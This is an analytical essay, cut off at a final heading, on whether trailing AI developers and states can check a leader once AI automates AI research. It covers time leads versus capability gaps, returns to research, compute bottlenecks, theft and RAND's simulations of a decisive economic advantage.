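# Whether trailing AI developers can check a leader when capability leads compound

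## What it means to check a leader, and why a lead might grow

In artificial intelligence (AI) development, the *leader* is the developer with the most capable AI systems, or the state that hosts that developer. A *follower* is a rival developer or state whose best systems are less capable. The leader is usually only months ahead. People who worry about one company or country gaining too much power through AI often take some comfort from this, since a leader has to consider what close rivals will do. But AI systems now carry out a growing part of the research that produces better AI systems. If that research speeds up a lot, a lead of a few months could mean a much larger gap in capability, and it is unclear whether followers could still restrain the leader.

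### Who leads and who follows at the end of 2026

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In China, dozens of developers build competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, and in June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Many Chinese developers publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four months on average. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at eight to ten months on tests with unpublished questions.

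Who counts as the leader depends on the contest. Among companies, the leader is whichever of the three American firms is ahead, and the other two are its nearest followers. Among states, the United States leads and China follows. Anthropic, which has an obvious stake, has told American policymakers that their task is largely to avoid squandering that lead. A check can work in one contest and be useless in the other. For example, the US government can order an American company to stop, but it has much less reason to hold back the American lead over China.

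These comparisons use publicly available models, but the leading companies have stronger ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) notes that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models may stay internal for longer. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI think some of their companies' unreleased models are too dangerous to release. The true lead is therefore probably longer than the public one, though not necessarily by the full delay, because followers may have unreleased models too.

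### Forms of check

A *check* is anything a follower can do that limits the leader's conduct, even if it doesn't stop the leader and the follower never catches up.

The mildest check on a leader is that its customers can leave. In Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, says that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An investor in the same article expects open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving perhaps 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. Losing that business would hold down the leader's prices and the revenue that pays for its next model. It would have little effect on the remaining 5%, presumably the work where being ahead matters most. Customers also can't boycott a model that the leader keeps for its own research.

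Rivals can also build defences. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* urges American agencies to invest in resilience against cyberattacks and biological threats, and a follower could do the same against a leader. How well this works varies by field. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include university researchers and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that attack and defence in computer security could both move at the speed of AI. Defence against a virus would be slower than the attack, because the virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

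A state has harsher options, such as threatening the leader or sabotaging its work. Chan and colleagues warn that states might act pre-emptively if they expect a rival to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. They want governments to make clear in advance whether and how they would deter another country from scaling up automated AI research. A follower can evidently do damage even with a model several months behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

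Followers can also pool resources. Open-weight publishing pools some of them without any agreement, since every developer can build on what another has released. Gul sees strength in the sheer number of Chinese developers, because the failure of one or two would not remove China from the frontier, but adds that they compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. Pooling would probably matter most for *compute*, the chips and running time that developers use to train and run AI models and to test ideas, because developers can copy a published model for almost nothing but cannot copy the data centres that supply compute.

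Regulation can also check a leader, though it fits the definition less neatly because a government can regulate a company without competing with it. Still, followers can press for rules, and a government often has weaker AI than the companies it oversees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would introduce outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a speed limit on AI-driven research. Under the speed limit, a developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the idea but estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would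 go further and bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has had it for 90 days. That rule would also give followers three months with the model, which may check the leader more than the wait itself. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a government could use badly drafted powers to slow every company except a favoured one.

Chan and colleagues write that existing checks in general work "only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others". That seems right, but whether a particular check works then depends on how large a lead counts as "vastly", and there is no reason to expect that threshold to be the same for a price war as for a nuclear deterrent.

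### Time lead and capability gap

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up two measures of how far ahead the leader is. The *time lead* is the calendar time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The *capability gap* is how much more the leader's systems can do than the follower's at the same moment.

Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models trail the leading models in both time and capability. Their four-month lag corresponds to an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress became ten times as fast for everyone and the follower still reached each level four months after the leader, the leader would be ahead by forty months of progress at today's pace. Even if the follower cut its lag to one month, the gap would equal ten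 months of today's progress, two and a half times what it is now.

The factor of ten comes from Chan and colleagues, who calculate that progress could become that much faster within about a year and a half of AI fully taking over AI research. This assumes that research keeps producing gains at the rates they take from historical data and that no other bottleneck appears. Those are big conditions, but the distinction holds for any speed-up, including a much smaller one.

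Acceleration alone is thus enough to widen the capability gap. The time lead also grows only if the follower takes longer than the leader did to make the same progress, perhaps because it has fewer chips or because the leader has stopped publishing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. If followers share the acceleration, the leader's time lead could stay the same.

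Whether to measure a lead in capability or in time depends on the check. A customer choosing between two products cares about the capability gap today. A legislature needs calendar time, and so does a hospital system that takes three months to patch its computers, however fast the frontier is moving. The published lags are backward-looking. Epoch AI measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level, and a follower four months behind on that measure might need more than four months to reach the frontier's current level.

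### Recursive improvement

*Recursive improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary research and development, where the products get better but the research process doesn't become more efficient. So progress takes more and more human effort as the problems get harder. The paper traces the idea of recursive improvement to I. J. Good in 1965.

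Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at AI research add to the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems. If AI systems reached the level of expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single frontier developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, while the leading companies now employ thousands. Software improvements can go round this loop very quickly because a developer can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first.

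Recursive improvement is a matter of degree. Amodei places it on a spectrum from AI writing code to filter training data, which companies have used for years, to models building their successors with no human involved, which AI cannot yet do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) finds that weak forms are arguably already at work, and expects physical steps such as chipmaking to dampen the stronger ones.

The loop could make a lead compound because the developer with the best model also has the best AI researchers, so its next model comes sooner, while the follower's research runs on older and weaker systems. But compute also limits how many AI researchers a developer can run and how many experiments they can try, so a follower with worse models and many more chips might keep up.

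Chan and colleagues list other things that slow the loop: discoveries tend to get harder, compute and data are limited, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs of three months or more. With a training run that long, a four-month lead is little more than one turn of the loop. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if turns keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero. Slower growth could still leave a follower a long way behind.

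### The case for balance and the case for a runaway leader

Those who expect followers to keep the leader in check point out that knowledge spreads between developers through papers, products, staff who change jobs, and theft, and that a follower can often copy what the leader had to discover. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) sets out the economic version of this argument, in which rivals also invest, imitate and shift resources, so early advantages shrink. The recent record gives this view some support. When Z.ai released GLM 5, Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, described those models' lag as holding steady at about six months. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wants a strong American lead, concedes in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that China has a clear path to being competitive unless American laboratories drastically improve their security.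 The argument also has a political side, since several followers that are each slightly weaker than the leader can together be stronger. And many who hold what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the "replacement doctrine" doubt that AI will yield weapons that let one side prevail over everybody else.

The opposing view, which Amadori and colleagues call the "dominance doctrine", is that the first developer to automate AI research will keep extending its lead. On this view, once AI does most of the work, the ability of the best available systems determines how fast research advances, and even a small lead at that point grows until nobody can close it. The leader could then turn it into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Aschenbrenner likewise writes that "a lead of mere months could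 be decisive". Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles. The forecasting company FutureSearch ranked Anthropic last of five companies on both data and compute, but still picked it to lead at the end of 2026 because it expected the best research feedback loop to decide the race. RAND adds that a lead can compound without recursive improvement, through data from a widely used product or through profits that pay for more infrastructure.

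Both arguments have a weakness. The evidence that followers keep up comes mostly from years when humans did most of the research, and it may be a poor guide to years when they don't. The argument for a runaway lead tends to assume that faster progress makes a leader impossible to catch, but faster progress alone widens only the capability gap. Much depends on whether knowledge leaks to followers before the leader's AI helps produce the next round of advances, and the leader has some control over that. When the independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that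 followers would learn something useful from this information and that it can keep them from getting it.

### Three questions for the evidence

Whether trailing developers and states can check a leader depends on whether the gap grows as AI takes over AI research, how large the gap must be for the leader to defeat resistance, and whether followers can close it in time.

Whether a lead grows only partly determines whether followers can check the leader. The gap could widen for years and still leave a nuclear-armed follower able to deter an attack, or it could hold steady at a size that already defeats some weaker defence. Theory, simulations and measurements of AI research all provide evidence about whether the gap will grow. How large it must be to defeat resistance depends on weapons, defences and politics, and we can learn very little about that from benchmark scores.

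Whether followers can close the gap in time depends partly on when they start. In RAND's simulations, a follower gets substantially higher returns from acting while the economic gap is still small than from trying to stop the leader's momentum later. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar problem for governments: legal and institutional safeguards can take years to build, and would come too late if work on them began only after the capabilities arrived.

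## Theory: what faster research does to a lead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputed a common view in AI forecasting before 2019 that no single project could overpower the rest, because it would have to innovate faster than all the others combined. Kokotajlo accepted the picture of the future behind this view, in which AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, only ten to a hundred times faster, and many projects would make progress, trading with and stealing from one another.

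The argument rests on a toy model in which each project discovers innovations at some rate and either publishes or hoards them. A project can use everything that is public plus its own hoard. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has the most to work with, even if all the others together discover far more. Its lead grows as long as it adds to its hoard slightly faster than the runner-up, because both draw on the same public stock. If having more innovations also speeds up research, the lead grows faster still. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

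That estimate also assumed that a 30-year technological lead would have been enough to conquer the industrial-era world, and that the required lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If progress were ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough.

### The mistake about time

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step, the claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for a few years. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that the original argument confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time.

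Kokotajlo illustrates the difference with two identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. In a second version, a strong wind pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the front car's acceleration. The wind stands for published discoveries, which everyone can use. The front car's lead in distance grows slightly, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply, because the second car is now moving fast and the gap it has to cover is only a little larger than before.

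The time lead is roughly the capability gap divided by the follower's pace. If the pace increases tenfold, the gap must also increase tenfold to keep the time lead the same. Kokotajlo concluded that this makes a decisive advantage unlikely to the extent that many projects contribute to progress, which is close to the opposite of the 2019 argument.

How much the correction matters depends on whether a leader's dominance comes from its lead in time or its lead in ideas. When a reader asked whether the lead in ideas might matter more, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and said he suspected that a better model would use it. The lead in ideas doesn't shrink when research speeds up.

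### Four months, worked through

Suppose the leader is four months of progress ahead, where one month of progress is what either developer achieves in a month at today's pace.

If both developers rely only on their own discoveries, and their research speeds up in the same way when they reach the same capability level, the follower stays four months behind and the capability gap grows in proportion to the pace of progress. Once the pace has doubled, the gap equals eight months of progress at the old pace.

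Shared ideas change this a lot. Assume that each developer makes its own discoveries in proportion to the ideas it already has, and that these make up a fixed share of the leader's new ideas. The rest are public. By the time the leader's pace has risen tenfold, the original four months have become roughly the following:

| Share of the leader's new ideas found in-house | Capability gap, in months of old-pace progress | Time lead |
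|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 4 months |
| 50% | 13 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 30% | 8 | 3 to 4 weeks |
| 10% | 5 | 2 weeks |
| None | 4 | 12 days |

Even after the correction, Kokotajlo thought that a corporation would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. On these numbers, its capability gap would double but its time lead would fall below four weeks. For the claim to hold, the corporation's share of research would probably have to rise during the transition, or a doubled capability gap would have to be enough for a decisive advantage.

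The leader does much better if it alone doubles its pace and none of its extra progress leaks to the follower. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from four months to 16. The time lead is also 16 months, because the follower is still moving at the old pace. If half of the leader's extra progress leaked, the follower would move at one and a half times the old pace, the gap would be ten months of progress, and the time lead would be between six and seven months.

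A runaway lead, as most people probably imagine it, depends on the follower staying slow. After four months the follower reaches the level at which the leader's pace doubled. If the follower's pace then doubles too, the gap stops growing at eight months of progress, measured at the original pace, and the leader is still four months ahead in time. A shortage of chips could stop the follower from speeding up.

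Progress could also hit a ceiling. An identical follower would then reach it four months after the leader, and the gap would close completely. This is reassuring only if the leader can't do anything irreversible in those four months, and if the ceiling comes before the gap has grown very large. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that matches top human experts. The estimate is very uncertain. A software ceiling also limits what a developer can do with a given number of chips, so a follower with fewer chips would still have less AI after reaching it.

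### When progress keeps accelerating

In some growth models, capability goes to infinity at a fixed date, T. A simple one sets capability equal to 1/(T−t), where t is the current date. Capability follows this curve if it grows at a rate proportional to its square.

With twelve months to go, the leader's capability is 1/12. The follower stays four months behind on the same curve, so its capability is 1/16 and the leader is 1.33 times as capable. With one month to go, the leader is at 1 and the follower at 1/5, a ratio of 5. With a week to go, the ratio is about 18.

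Under exponential growth, the ratio between a leader's capability and that of a follower a fixed time behind stays constant, because both developers multiply their capability by the same factor every month. The ratio rises only if growth is faster than exponential. Ord describes a class of curves that grow faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, for example when the rate of progress is proportional to capability times its logarithm. The ratio keeps rising on that curve too. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. The curve could still describe the early part of an S-shape well, and if the plateau is many orders of magnitude higher, that early part covers most of what a follower would worry about.

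### Returns to research

Whether AI research would accelerate like this depends largely on a number called r, the *returns to research*. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools built around a model. Software doubles when a developer can get twice as much useful work from the same hardware.

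They explain the idea with a single AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two systems need three months for the first and four systems need four and a half months for the second. Progress keeps slowing because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If each later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings keep speeding up, and in the toy model infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

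At the boundary, r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so doublings arrive at a steady rate. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson use the term *software intelligence explosion* for accelerating progress driven by AI-made software improvements, without any more chips.

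For a follower, the difference between a low and a high r is enormous. Eth and Davidson work out what happens if the first doubling after full automation takes a month:

- **With r at 0.7**, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. A leader four months ahead has made almost three doublings when the follower starts, which puts it about sevenfold ahead. Ten months after the leader started, it has made five doublings and the follower between three and four, so the leader is only about two and a half times ahead.
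- **With r at 3**, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. The whole series adds up to 81 days, so the leader would run into the limits of software before the follower had even started.

The second result ignores the time it takes to train a new model, which Eth and Davidson expect to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Training runs could get shorter as algorithms improve, although a developer would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten them. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into eight months. A four-month lead would cover about two and a half runs at the start and many more towards the end.

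Nobody has measured r for a company whose research is fully automated, because no such company exists. Existing estimates of r come from comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates from Epoch AI of 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. They start with a range of about 1 to 4, then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because hardware was also growing when the historical gains were made. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has fully automated the research, hardware stays constant and people don't slow it down.

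Chan and colleagues use newer central estimates of r, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. In two of those areas, the 90% range also includes values below 1. Using averages, they calculate that the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the one before. On that schedule, a four-month lead is initially slightly less than one doubling. After about 17 months, the leader has made nine doublings and a follower on the same path between four and five, so the leader's software is more than twenty times as efficient. The true value of r could easily be lower than these estimates. The data come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips.

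AI has not yet reached this stage. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that research productivity would have to rise by about 15% with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index for acceleration to sustain itself. From figures reported by Anthropic's engineers, they calculate a current gain of roughly 9% per point. They think this is probably too high, but also that the number has been rising. They warn that the loop could speed up narrow skills such as optimising code long before messier kinds of work. A leader might then be years ahead in software and mathematics but only months ahead in everything else, so some kinds of check could fail well before others.

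### Ten years of progress in one

If r is above 1, progress accelerates, but r alone doesn't determine how far it goes. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate what happens after a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems working at 30 times human speed. They hold compute constant and draw three main quantities from wide ranges. The initial speed-up of software progress ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, and r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In the simulations, software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and r falls as software approaches them.

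They give the following probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Ten years of progress in one year is the tenfold pace used earlier, so a constant four-month lead is again worth, on average, 40 months of progress at the ordinary pace. Davidson and Houlden say that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year. Forty months of growth at that rate multiplies effective compute by about 2,000. By Forethought's rule of thumb, that is about the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the follower would be one such generation behind.

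But that is an average, and in an accelerating year the last four months contain more progress than the first four. The four-month column avoids this problem. On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, a four-month lead has about a 40% chance of being worth three years or more at some point, and about a 10% chance of being worth at least ten.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these numbers depend heavily on judgement. They start from the image-recognition figure of 1.4 for r and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise it again to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get easy gains from new scales of hardware, and finally to 1.2 because returns probably get worse over time. Any one of the larger adjustments could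 be wrong by enough to put r below 1. The simulation also leaves out pauses for safety or legal review, which would slow progress, and new chips, which would speed it up.

### Could a shortage of compute stop the acceleration?

The best-developed objection is that ideas are of little use until they are tested, and testing them takes chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version, which is that if researchers and experiments complement each other, a software-driven acceleration can last only until experiments run short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other, but noted that complementary inputs are common in other parts of the economy.

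Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. When it is close to 0, a developer needs both in fixed proportions, so a million extra AI researchers would be mostly idle without more chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour at leading AI developers, and got two opposite answers. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so the acceleration could go ahead. When they account for experiments that must grow with the largest models, the elasticity is about 0, and more labour alone may achieve very little. Their data are thin, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings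 inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson offer several replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. With abundant AI labour, a developer could choose its experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. It could also use methods that need few large experiments, such as building better tools around existing models.

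The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the best current model, and the best model keeps growing, the developer can't run a larger number of useful experiments than before. The reply about small experiments is better because, if it's right, useful experiments don't have to be so large. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on this is inconclusive.

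Compute could also be a limit because some algorithms help only at large scale. A developer with a fixed number of chips might find new methods that it can't yet use. Cunningham and colleagues show that in an extreme version of this, capability stagnates once compute stops growing, however good the algorithms get.

People could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only humans can do. Making AI more efficient increases the amount of AI labour, but AI has to become more capable before it can take over the human tasks.

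A compute bottleneck would reduce the advantage that a leader gets from having better AI researchers, which would help a rival with a similar number of chips. But it would hurt a rival with far fewer chips, which couldn't make up for the shortage with clever software. The competition among American companies might then stay close while China fell further behind, at least until China could build more chips.

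If software alone can't sustain the acceleration, AI might still sustain it by helping to design and manufacture chips. Forethought thinks this is more likely to work, but slower, because new chip factories take years to build. It would also spread power more widely, first to countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, and later perhaps to countries with a strong industrial base, including China. Over those years, a four-month lead in software would matter little, and someone else might take the lead.

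### Do time leads stay constant?

Most arguments that a small lead will become decisive assume that the follower stays the same amount of time behind as progress speeds up. This holds if the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same pace, only later. That is a reasonable starting point for two American companies with similar resources, but a poor one for a follower with far fewer chips.

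In Davidson and Houlden's model, a follower with half as many chips as the leader can run half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. With the model's median values, the follower's software improves at about 57% of the leader's speed when starting from the same level, so progress that takes the leader a year takes the follower 21 months. Over that stretch, a four-month lead grows to about thirteen months, even if the follower makes no mistakes and the leader has no secrets. The lead grows more if compute is a tighter bottleneck than in the model.

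Other pressures shorten the time lead. A leader that refuses to sell its innovations gives up revenue, and a rival that does sell may eventually outspend it. Kokotajlo didn't expect this pressure to grow as research sped up, since investors already fund AI companies through years of losses. Followers could also agree to share their discoveries with one another but not with the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work well, because AI research depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face. That argument was more convincing in 2019 than it would be if AI systems did most of the research, since developers can copy them.

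The size of the lead also depends on how much followers steal. The 2019 argument assumed that leaks and spying would become only slightly more common while research became ten to a hundred times faster, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as before. Kokotajlo wasn't very confident about this. Followers can use AI to steal, and if it makes hacking faster and cheaper, they might take the leader's models, code and training methods more often as progress speeds up, which would shrink the time lead. The leader can also use AI to defend itself, and its AI is better, so it isn't clear who would gain more.

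Theft at a constant rate is enough to limit the leader's lead in time. A follower that copies the leader's best model and methods once a year, and has the chips to use them, can never be much more than a year behind, however fast the leader moves. But the capability gap between thefts grows as research speeds up. If the leader makes ten years of progress, measured at today's pace, every year, the follower could be almost ten years of progress behind just before its next theft. To keep that gap to four months of progress, it would have to steal successfully every twelve days.

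A stolen AI model is also useful sooner than most stolen secrets. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. A follower with enough chips could use a stolen model for its own research almost at once. One theft at the right moment could therefore erase a lead that took years to build, but the lead would start growing again straight away if the follower had fewer chips than the leader.

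## Simulations of a leading and a following economy

A leader can use better AI to earn more as well as to do better research, and can spend the extra income on chips that the follower can't afford. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Tobias Sytsma of RAND simulates this for two economic blocs over 20 years.

A leader has a *decisive economic advantage*, as RAND defines it, when economic feedback keeps widening its initial lead and, barring a large outside shock, nothing the follower could feasibly do would restore the balance in time to matter. The definition depends more on the direction of the gap than on its size, so a bloc that is barely ahead may have this advantage, but no bloc has it while the gap is closing. The main difference from a decisive strategic advantage is that the leader can't necessarily force the follower to do anything.

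### Four gaps that feed one another

RAND assumes that both blocs have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can do, so that AI and human labour are interchangeable. The simulation then follows four gaps between the leader and the follower:

- **Technology**: how much each unit of labour produces, whether a human or an AI supplies it.
- **Deployment**: how much AI labour the economy actually uses.
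- **Hardware**: the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.
- **Capital**: all other productive assets, such as factories and machines.

Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gap in output per person is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where Δκ is the capital gap, Δx the technology gap and Δz the deployment gap. RAND sets α, capital's share of income, at 0.3. Suppose the leader's technology is twice as good and its workforce, counting AI, is three times as large per person. With no more capital than the follower, it produces 3.5 times as much. Once investment has caught up with its higher productivity, it produces six times as much. RAND runs the model with both fast and slow investment, and finds that slow investment delays a growing gap but can't stop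 it.

Hardware matters because a bloc can't run more AI than its data centres can support. If hardware is plentiful, and any temporary head start has worn off, two equations determine whether the lead grows:

- yearly change in the technology gap = λxΔx + βΔz
- yearly change in the deployment gap = ρΔx + λzΔz

The two λs describe what each gap does by itself. A negative value means that it shrinks, for example because the follower copies the leader's technology, and a positive value means that it grows. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ how much better technology leads to wider use. Both gaps close over time only if

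λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ.

In words, the forces that close the gaps must outweigh both any tendency of a gap to widen itself and the feedback between the two gaps. If each gap by itself would shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year, halving in about three and a half years, λxλz is only 0.04. The lead would then grow if β and ρ were each slightly above 0.2.

A lead can grow in three ways. If λx is positive, better technology directly produces a larger technology lead, which is RAND's version of an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative, the lead can still grow through what RAND calls a *development flywheel*, in which the leader uses AI more widely, learns from that use and improves its AI, which leads to still wider use. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also invest its extra income in data centres, run more AI, learn more and earn more. The lead grows in this third way if βμ > λx(λh + μ),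 where μ is how strongly extra income raises hardware investment and λh is how the hardware gap changes by itself. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the leader from a follower that can't afford to build as much.

### Where the top rate comes from

The most important number is λx. RAND takes the lower limit for λx, −0.30, from research on how quickly technical knowledge loses its value. The upper limit, 0.50, has no historical precedent, so RAND constructs it from Eth and Davidson's work on automated AI research.

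If software efficiency doubles every six months, its logarithm grows by about 1.4 a year. Automated research that makes progress four times as fast adds three times that, or 4.2. RAND then assumes that only half of software progress matters for the wider economy's technology, which reduces the figure to 2.1, and that only a quarter of the leader's advantage survives copying and other spillovers, which reduces it to slightly more than 0.5.

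At that rate, the technology gap doubles about every 1.4 years. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's technology to the follower's, so each doubling squares that ratio. If the leader's technology starts out twice as good as the follower's, it is four times as good after 1.4 years, 16 times after 2.8 years and 256 times after a little over four years.

This step does not follow from RAND's calculation, in which the leader's technology would grow faster than the follower's by 0.5 a year whatever the size of the gap. In the simulation, RAND multiplies the 0.5 by the gap, so the leader's extra growth increases as it pulls ahead. The two versions agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A twofold technology lead grows to a hundredfold lead in about eight years if the extra growth stays constant, and in less than four years in RAND's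 version.

The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. That might be true for a few months if the follower is a few months behind, but RAND keeps λx fixed for all 20 years.

A better justification for a positive λx is that a constant time lead becomes a growing capability gap when progress accelerates. This holds even if both blocs automate their research. A λx of 0.5 would then mean that the pace of progress doubles every 1.4 years, which could plausibly happen for a while. Over 20 years, though, the pace would have to increase about 22,000-fold, and the model has no ceiling on technology to prevent that. RAND acknowledges that if copying got easier as the gap grew, the gap could become very large but would stay finite.

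### What happened in 4,000 runs

RAND ran the model 4,000 times, drawing parameter values at random from wide ranges because nobody knows the true ones. In each run, the leader gets a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which outside advantages widen its lead in technology, deployment and hardware and then fade.

A head start here is how long the leader enjoys its outside advantages, which is different from a time lead. The strength of those advantages also varies. With the strongest advantage, a 24-month head start makes the leader's technology about seven times as good as the follower's before any feedback, but with a weak advantage it makes very little difference.

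RAND counts how many runs end with the leader's income per person at least 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio from equality in 20 years, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If the two blocs had equal populations, a leader that then spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output.

| Head start | Gap eventually closes (slow / fast investment) | 100-fold income gap by year 20 (slow / fast investment) |
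|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24% / 20% | 39% / 46% |
| 6 months | 22% / 20% | 45% / 53% |
| 12 months | 20% / 21% | 46% / 57% |
| 24 months | 20% / 22% | 58% / 62% |

The share of runs in which the gap closes barely depends on the size of the leader's head start. RAND presents this as a result, but it follows almost directly from the equations, because in a model of this kind a larger initial gap makes later gaps larger without changing whether they grow or shrink.

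Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). Another 80 reached it mainly through investment in hardware. Only two did so through the development flywheel alone, because a bloc that rapidly expands its use of AI usually runs short of hardware. RAND reports that the median time to reach the gap was about ten years with self-reinforcing technology, though some runs took only three, and about 14.5 years without it.

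### Why the shares are not forecasts

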